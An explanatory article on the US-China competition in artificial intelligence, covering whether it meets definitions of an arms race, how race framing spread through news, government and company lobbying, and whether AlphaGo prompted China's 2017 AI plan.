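# The AI race between nations: scientific breakthroughs, strategic competition and the pace of development

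## What an AI race between nations would be

The AI race is the common name for the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, executives and journalists have called it a race since about 2017, and in July 2025 the White House titled its national AI plan "Winning the Race". The name implies that somebody can win and that competing makes the technology arrive sooner. Neither is obviously true, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two American law professors, rejects the first claim outright.

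Strictly, an AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its AI development because it expects another side to gain by arriving first. Two countries that invest heavily in AI for reasons of their own are not racing, however fast they move. People can also race by mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace, blogging as worldspiritsockpuppet, imagines chess champions who behave as if they were in a chess tournament, playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

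### The technology and the racers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work of building them. Developers train these systems by feeding them huge amounts of text, images and code and adjusting their internal numbers, called parameters, to improve their predictions. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

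Compute is the closest AI equivalent to a count of battleships, but it is an imperfect measure because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and because chips are used to run finished models as well as to train new ones. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites an estimate that running models made up about a quarter of the demand for data-centre capacity in 2025 and will overtake training by 2030.

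Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. No agreed test for it exists. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of commissioned essays, did not require its contributors to use a set definition of AGI or of racing. Its editors noted afterwards that several contributors had described a competition to reach an AGI-enabled weapon capability without defining it.

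Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, may matter more over decades than the technology's invention. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, gives the industrial revolution as his example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head between 1830 and 1890. Russia's grew by 7 per cent over the same period, even though the steam engine was known there.

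Companies train the frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Governments fund this work, buy its products and regulate it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) therefore counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and calls both barely controlled. Alliances matter because hardly any country owns the whole supply chain. According to Späth, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 92 per cent of the most advanced chips. It depends on chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which contain American parts, while China refines about 90 per cent of the rare earths that electronics need. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) listed Canada, France and Singapore as competitors, but Späth now thinks that states other than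 the United States and China can only choose whom to depend on, and on what terms.

### Four finish lines

The race gets its urgency from the goal of reaching AGI first. The argument is that if the first AGI could take over AI research and improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. AI knowledge leaks through papers, copied outputs and poached researchers, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers. Self-improvement would have to compound exponentially to outpace these leaks, and they expect hardware and electricity to slow it first. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-printing machines have lasted for decades, but attribute them to factories and craft knowledge that spread slowly. Whether a small AI lead could become decisive therefore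 depends largely on whether it grows faster than others can copy it, which is still unsettled.

The United States is ahead on frontier models. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. He also thought the gap between the two countries' best models was already marginal for routine work such as drafting and translation.

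Which country is ahead depends on the goal of the race. Military superiority depends on getting AI into the armed forces. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre saw the United States as weak in this area because its procurement was slow and its security agencies lacked early access to the newest models, while the Chinese state could direct civilian technology to military use. Later events complicate this assessment. Späth reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's software, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. China has fought no comparable war, so outsiders have little to compare this with. There may also be a limit to what any lead can achieve. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with a massive AGI-driven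 advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

China leads in some areas of economic diffusion. Kahl and Mitre point to its factories, which install more industrial robots than any other country's, while American firms excel in software.

The remaining finish line is control of the technology that other countries use. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined it by market share, saying that America has won if 80 per cent of the world runs on American chips and software. Europe's reliance on American cloud companies gives Washington a head start, and that reliance is likely to last, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). Supplying the technology also gives Washington power over who can use it. The Spectator describes a 2026 order in which the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most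 advanced models. In poorer countries, though, Kahl and Mitre find that China is filling a gap with cheap, adequate systems and subsidised infrastructure.

A government cannot fully pursue all four at once. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that a state preparing for a war fought with AI should keep its best systems to itself, while a state that wants to dominate the AI market should sell them. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. The decision helped American market share but, in Kahl's view, risked helping Chinese firms spread their own technology.

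### Is it an arms race?

The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by the rivalry between their forces and not by domestic causes. The rivals must be roughly comparable and their defence policies closely linked. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25 per cent.

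Scharre found that military AI failed this test. The United States and China arguably qualify as rivals, he wrote, but spending was too low. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described a competition over which military can best adopt the technology. He prefers the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

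His argument depends on size, since a small item can grow very fast. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI request, a narrower count than Bloomberg's, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year. But doubling an item that makes up 0.7 per cent of a budget adds only 0.7 percentage points to the budget's growth, and Wallace's threshold applies to the whole budget.

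The American request for fiscal 2027 casts more doubt on the claim. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, a little-known office that tests drones and autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives the full defence request as $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current year. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a further $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together, these sums for autonomy and AI would take close to 7 per cent of the total, though not all of that would go to AI, since many drones still have human pilots.

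Only $1 billion of the requested autonomy money is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Most of the rest depends on a special bill that Congress had not passed by mid-October 2026. The administration wanted $350 billion for that bill, and the House had proposed $60 billion. Wallace's test also has to be met by both countries. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, found that Chinese spending rose 7.4 per cent in 2025, which was above the normal rate but below the threshold, while American spending fell 7.5 per cent. So Scharre's verdict held through 2025. If Congress grants the full request, the United States may meet its half of the test, but someone would still have to show that the increase was a response to China rather than to the year's other wars and shortages.

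One reply is that defence budgets are the wrong place to look, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and companies pay for most of it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the contest as one over industrial inputs: compute, chip plants and talent. A government can race for those by subsidising a factory, speeding up planning approval for a power station, dropping a safety rule or blocking a rival's imports, and none of this is recorded as military spending. Scharre largely concedes the point, adding only that private investment on this scale makes "arms" the wrong word.

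But if every investment in a general-purpose technology counts as racing, hardly anything could count as evidence against a race. James Lewis remarks in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* that nobody spoke of an internet arms race 25 years ago. Spending totals alone cannot distinguish a race from a boom, because that requires knowing why each side sped up.

### Three explanations

Three explanations of the pace of AI development lead to different expectations. The breakthrough explanation is that surprising scientific results set off national efforts and determined their pace. The state-rivalry explanation is that competition between governments did both. The company-rivalry explanation is that commercial competition between developers set the pace, whatever governments said. It does not cover what set off the national efforts.

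| Explanation | What came first | Who pays | If the supposed cause goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | A surprising result, then national plans | Existing funders of research, with governments joining after the surprise | Without the result, national efforts start later; without the rivalry, research keeps its pace |
| State rivalry | Hostility and strategic plans, then AI programmes | Governments, directly or through contracts and subsidies | If relations thaw or the rival drops out, spending and speed fall |
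| Company rivalry | A competitor's product, then faster releases elsewhere | Investors and customers | A thaw between governments changes little; a monopoly or a shortage of capital slows the work |

Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan that follows a breakthrough may have been in preparation for years. The payment test is also incomplete, since a government that scraps a regulation spends nothing and may still speed up development. The last column covers what would have happened without the supposed cause. Knowing this would be decisive, but it can't be observed directly, so one has to look for near substitutes, such as export bans, pauses, or periods when relations were better. Arbel and Tokson make a counterfactual prediction that without a policy built on racing, ordinary competitive pressure would continue and development would not stall, which is what the company-rivalry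 explanation implies.

Breakthroughs and rivalry are likely to act together. Suppose neither a breakthrough nor rivalry alone would have added anything to a government's AI budget, but together they added $10 billion. Without either one, the whole increase would disappear, so all of it could be attributed to either. There is then no way to single out one as the "real" cause, but it is still possible to say what would happen if one were absent.

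Competition between companies in different countries adds a further complication. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 had shown that the approach worked at scale, so competitors redirected their efforts towards it. The breakthrough set the pace for one firm chasing another, but because the firms were American and Chinese, it looked from outside like a contest between nations.

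Why people came to believe in a race is a separate question from how fast AI develops, and may have a different answer. Bennett School of Public Policy (2024) traces the story of national rivalry to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and to China's goal of AI leadership by 2030; company lobbying later reinforced it. The belief certainly came before heavy military spending on AI. In December 2019, when AI took less than 1 per cent of the US defence budget, Foreign Policy (2019) rebutted presidential candidate Andrew Yang's claim in a debate that America was losing the AI arms race. Speeches are therefore poor evidence of what drove AI development. But a government that believes in a race may act on that belief and so start one. An essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) treats this as the main danger of the idea, whether or not the idea is accurate.

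### Timeline

- 1982: Japan begins its Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build reasoning computers.
- 1983: The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, starts the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in answer to Japan.
- 2015: AI and robotics researchers warn of a global AI arms race in an open letter.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind later language models.
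- July 2017: China's government sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- 2018: Michael Griffin, a US under secretary of defense, says that America is not yet in an AI arms race.
- November 2019: The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sends Congress its interim report.
- October 2022: The United States imposes chip controls, export rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.
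- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1.
- November 2024: A US congressional commission calls for a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump signs an order to secure American AI "dominance".
- July 2025: Washington and Beijing each publish an AI plan.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
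- April 2026: The Pentagon details its $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare.
- September 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.
- October 2026: Hegseth presses Congress for the command's money, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports.

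## How AI came to be described as a race

Race framing, the description of AI development as a contest that one nation must win, appears in many speeches, government plans and advertisements, and in testimony. These sources show who made the claim, to whom, and what they were asking for. They can't show whether the speakers believed it, and they aren't evidence that it made engineers work faster. Comparing people's public and private statements helps a little in judging their sincerity, but outsiders can rarely do this.

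### Counting race talk in the news

*Mainframes*, a 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to measure how common it was to describe AI as a race. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the American site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for a "competition frame", which covered any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies. Examples included "arms race", "battle for talent" and "Sputnik moment". A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that shocks a government into action, as the Soviet satellite did in 1957.

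The researchers also coded the purpose of each use of the frame. Most uses were meant to explain the state of the world, but a growing share were meant to argue for a change of policy or criticise the frame itself. The Americans who used the frame to argue for policy change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon.

A second CSET study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered far more text. It ran a keyword search on 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. The search recorded a competition frame wherever a term such as "rivalry", "battle" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It found 1,702 cases of this frame, compared with 688 for AI taking jobs, 670 for AI as an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. The competition frame appeared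 in only 1.3 per cent of the AI articles from 2020, and more than 95 per cent of the AI articles from the whole period used none of the four frames.

In both studies, the number of race articles grew mainly because newspapers wrote more about AI. Race articles peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015. In 2020, newspapers published 728 of the 1,702 race articles, but these made up only 1.3 per cent of that year's AI coverage. That percentage implies about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, some 45 per cent of the nine-year total.

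The 2015 peak came before AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and China's plan of 2017, the events usually said to have started the talk of a race. The most likely explanation is that race language came first and China became the rival later. In 2015, AI researchers were warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons, and articles about killer robots peaked. But the studies can't confirm this explanation, because they counted rivalry between companies together with rivalry between states.

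The keyword search had other weaknesses. Press-release services supplied about 30 per cent of the competition cases, and the database lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six that the search should have caught, which they considered reassuring. But at that rate (2.4 per cent), the search would have missed about 3,000 of the 125,567 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it caught under all four frames together. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the true counts could easily be double those reported. The data also stop in 2020, so they can't show how ChatGPT changed writing about AI.

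### From China's plan to America's

From 2017, China was the named opponent in the race. American defence circles noticed its new AI plan at once. According to Transformer, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the moment to the space race.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, turned the idea of a race into a policy programme. In its final report, published in 2021, the commission argued that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chip-making machines. WIRED magazine traced the chip controls of October 2022 to a group of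 officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Several of those officials had also worked at CSET, where researchers were warning that talk of an arms race could weaken safety and cooperation, so people could evidently favour strict controls on China and still dislike the metaphor.

Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. In the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often spoke of hostile competition between countries and of keeping America's lead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the transcripts, finds that several senators then took up the link between unrestricted development and American values. The transcripts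 don't show whether those senators already held that view.

In 2024 AGI became the goal of the race. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, thought the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion. These investments are weak evidence about his sincerity, since someone who believed the essay would have made them too.

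The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, crediting the idea to a draft from the RAND think tank. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the necessary chips. The group would then offer authoritarian states a share in AI's economic benefits if they adopted liberal democracy. States that refused would face a military made superior by AI.

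The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024 and recommended, without binding force, that the United States race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

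American officials talked in similar terms outside public speeches. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff had come back to China. Such conversations are better evidence of sincerity than a speech, although officials who brief reporters also expect their remarks to be published.

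President Trump continued to describe AI as a race but changed its goal. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by stating that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure, pressure against state AI laws and quicker government purchasing, above all by the Pentagon. Several of his officials doubted that AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. They and David Sacks defined winning as gaining market share. Within four years, US officials had used the word "race" to describe competition over military readiness, AGI and sales.

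### What companies asked for

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies used the framing of AI as a race. A companion article in Transformer, by one of the four, sets out the main cases, which come from advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony, policy filings and press investigations.

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
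|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta), Senate testimony, 2018 | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition | American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, House testimony | Faster adoption of AI by the military | China was spending three times as much on AI |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models | The bill would let China take the lead |
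| OpenAI, filing on the Action Plan, 2025 | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | More than 30 mentions, with China invoked in every proposal |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake the West economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

The last two rows contradict each other, but that is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. Every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival if the race is to AGI, but keeps a customer from switching to a Chinese supplier if the race is for market share. Each view also suits the firm that holds it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them. The US government has not settled the matter either. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift in American priorities from guarding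 chips to exporting a whole "stack" of chips, data storage and models. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* is harsher, arguing that Washington claims to put technological leadership first while selling China advanced hardware for a cut of the proceeds.

Regulation is the other main target of the race argument. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He sees its high point as a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race, but it never became law.

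Describing AI as a race with China does seem to help win government support. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Altman had used the argument with American intelligence officials as early as 2017. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell him that America must win the "AI war". Wang's company had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made the same case, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the framing is a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

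It is harder to establish how much the talk of a race achieved. The Pentagon might have bought the same software without hearing about China, and most of these firms had other lobbyists and arguments. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

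### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 several news outlets reported, partly correctly, that the race with China had stopped an executive order on AI safety. The order dealt mainly with hacking, because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Companies would have volunteered their most capable models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* adds that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licences, and that some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. The White House had arranged a signing ceremony for 21 May, and some of the invited executives were already on their way when Trump pulled the order.

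Trump cited the race with China when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press, 2026). A second reason, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), was his fear that oversight could become a "blocker" while AI was bringing investment and jobs.

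Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, citing unnamed people, credits Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. The Decoder places their calls with Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning. But one Washington Post source said Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after he had already spoken to Sacks and made his decision. Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Post's account in Greek, includes Musk's reply that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained.

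The evidence about Sacks is stronger. A White House official told Politico that Sacks rang the president that morning without telling anyone and derailed the order. According to MundoNow's *Trump frena orden sobre inteligencia artificial tras presión de David Sacks* (2026), which relays Politico's report, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating voluntarily and that federal reviews would slow them down against China. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. OpenAI, which had invoked China in every proposal of its 2025 filing, supported the order. By 3 June Trump had signed an executive order on AI, according to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026). The race argument had therefore blocked one text for a time but had not stopped the president from signing an order.

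In September, Trump again described AI as a race. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two of the three men had spent years warning Washington about China, and the president was now using their argument against them. Yet his own senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

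### Is the framing right?

A company can profit from a true claim, so the lobbying record doesn't refute the idea of a race. The best case for it starts with China's stated goal of world leadership by 2030. Chinese systems have also come close to American ones. Abiri, who opposes the framing, cites figures in which the performance gap fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. In Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, Henrietta Levin of CSIS says there is growing agreement in both capitals that success in AI could be the dominant factor in their rivalry. If the leading state were authoritarian, it could use its advantage for surveillance, censorship and military coercion, with no election or free press to restrain it. Defenders of the framing can make this case even if Beijing isn't racing to AGI today, because China is near the front and could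 decide to race, and a country that had slowed down might lose its lead before it could react.

Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from the narrowing gap. If a lead disappears within months, he argues, giving up safety rules to gain one is a lasting sacrifice for a temporary advantage. He also disputes that rules slow companies much, and says that clear ones can reduce the uncertainty that holds back investment. Whether he or the defenders are right depends on two empirical questions: how much regulation slows development, and how China closed the gap. If Chinese developers caught up mainly by learning from American models, racing would be largely futile, as Arbel and Tokson argue. If they caught up mainly through their own research, an American slowdown could put them in front.

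Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the premise that two countries are racing. In a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, he writes that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He finds that hardly anyone outside the West promotes the strong version of the story, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. His claim about China can be checked against Chinese plans, budgets and computing projects. The charge that American companies benefit from the story is well documented, but it has no bearing on China's intentions.

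The argument about an authoritarian lead is only partly empirical. Rendall and colleagues accept that being overtaken by a rival is a real danger, but they also warn that a race could make war more likely and could lead developers to neglect safety until people lose control of AI. Evidence can improve the estimates of all three risks, but people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much extra risk of losing control would be worth accepting to avoid a Chinese victory.

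The critics' most distinctive argument is that describing AI development as a race can turn it into one. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Suppose American leaders announce that they must beat China. Chinese officials hear a threat, spend more and become less cautious. American officials take the extra spending as proof that they were right and speed up, so both governments end up racing although neither intended to. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so they urge the United States to avoid provoking it.

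Every step in this chain could in principle be observed, but there is little direct evidence. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting there complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits the theory, but it is a single second-hand report, and it describes the mood of a debate rather than a change in spending. Evidence that Chinese officials enlarged a programme because of American race talk would be much stronger. The 2017 plan doesn't count as such evidence, because it came before the American documents and helped to prompt them.

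## What governments did after AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 are the obvious cases for testing whether surprising results set off national AI efforts, and none of them passes all three tests. First, a government should have had no comparable programme before the result. Second, its officials should have cited the result when they argued for one. Third, the result should have alarmed other governments, including those friendly to the country that produced it. If it alarmed only a rival, the rivalry explains at least part of the response.

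### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to propose promising moves and one to estimate which player was ahead, so that it had to search only a small fraction of the positions. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. In 2014, according to Quartz, people still thought such a result was a decade away.

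On 20 July 2017, less than eight weeks after Ke's last game against AlphaGo, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's goals in English.

| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
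| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The sums are output targets for Chinese industry. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. The 2030 target for the core industry is roughly $150 billion, which some readers abroad seem to have mistaken for a budget. Elsa Kania (2018), one of the plan's translators, told a House committee that China had not committed to spending $150 billion on AI, despite frequent claims that it had.

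The best-known evidence that AlphaGo prompted the plan comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They told the New York Times that the Go defeats had affected the country's politicians, and the newspaper described a "Sputnik moment". The professors were in a position to know, but Quartz notes that the newspaper did not name them. Much of the later reporting rests on their word and is not independent evidence. CNAS (2017), for example, cites them for the claim that the games spurred politicians to invest, and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* takes its Sputnik comparison from the same article.

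Accounts of AlphaGo's influence on China have since become more definite. Harvard's Belfer Center presents AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol as the start of China's AI surge. The Council on Foreign Relations says China learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide future economic and military superiority and that China was behind.

Some evidence of a shock doesn't depend on the two professors. Ding reports that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu reached their 2016 high just after Lee's defeat. In April 2016, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command. This shows that the match got the attention of the public and at least part of the army, but not that it led to the plan.

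### What China had already planned

Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. The plan's method went back to 2006, when the State Council issued a fifteen-year science plan with sixteen "megaprojects", large state-funded programmes in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors. AI was part of national policy by July 2015, eight months before Lee played AlphaGo. That month's Internet+ Action Plan called for new services based on AI and for strong Chinese AI companies, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

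A three-year plan for the Internet and AI followed in May 2016. Weeks after the Lee match, the Chinese journal Science & Technology Review reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles the state's economic planning, and other departments were already hurrying to draft it. AlphaGo may have sped up their work, but they had already taken up the subject.

The Fudan University notice *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) is more informative about the 2017 plan itself. The science ministry had commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draw up a strategy for leading AI development in 2030, and on 1 September 2016 the academy convened an expert committee on "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". The committee discussed big data, group intelligence, reasoning across media, hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems, and the same headings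 appear in the State Council's plan ten months later.

The 2030 goal was almost nine months old when Ke Jie played AlphaGo. This rules out the popular account, given by the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee in an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers*, that the match was China's Sputnik moment. The State Council dated its finished text 8 July 2017, six weeks after the match, and a document that long, with tasks for many ministries, takes more than six weeks to write. The state planners had also said in February 2017 that they would fund a deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu, Quartz reports. Before Ke played, MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* put the government's pledge to the AI industry at about $15 billion by 2018. That figure could be another sales target mistaken for a budget, because it is close to 100 billion yuan and the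 2016 plan had set a goal of about that size for the market.

The Lee match is harder to dismiss, because it came before the September committee. The megaprojects offer a rough check. AI was not on the new list of fifteen that the government announced in July 2016, and officials added it only in February 2017. AlphaGo is an obvious candidate for what raised AI's standing between those dates, but if the match in March had been a Sputnik moment for politicians, they might have been expected to get AI onto the July list.

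The other candidate is the United States. In October 2016 the Obama White House published the first of three reports on AI, and Chinese searches for the term jumped again. Ding cites analysts who infer from similarities between the two governments' documents that the State Council's drafters knew these reports well. China's military had been watching the United States for longer. After the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, a plan to stay ahead of rivals through new technology, the Chinese military revised its own modernisation plans and put more into AI. But Ding warns that Americans tend to assume other governments react to events as Americans would. The first White House report also came out a month after the expert committee first met, so the reports may have shaped the plan's contents but can't have been the reason for commissioning it.

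In the opening part of the plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were treating it as a strategy for national security. It also wanted AI to provide a new source of economic growth and help with an ageing population. The opening does not mention AlphaGo, but this proves little, because a Chinese cabinet was unlikely to cite a board game won by an American company's subsidiary. The State Council's decision to mention other countries' strategies is better evidence of its motives, though governments often cite other countries to justify what they already want to do.

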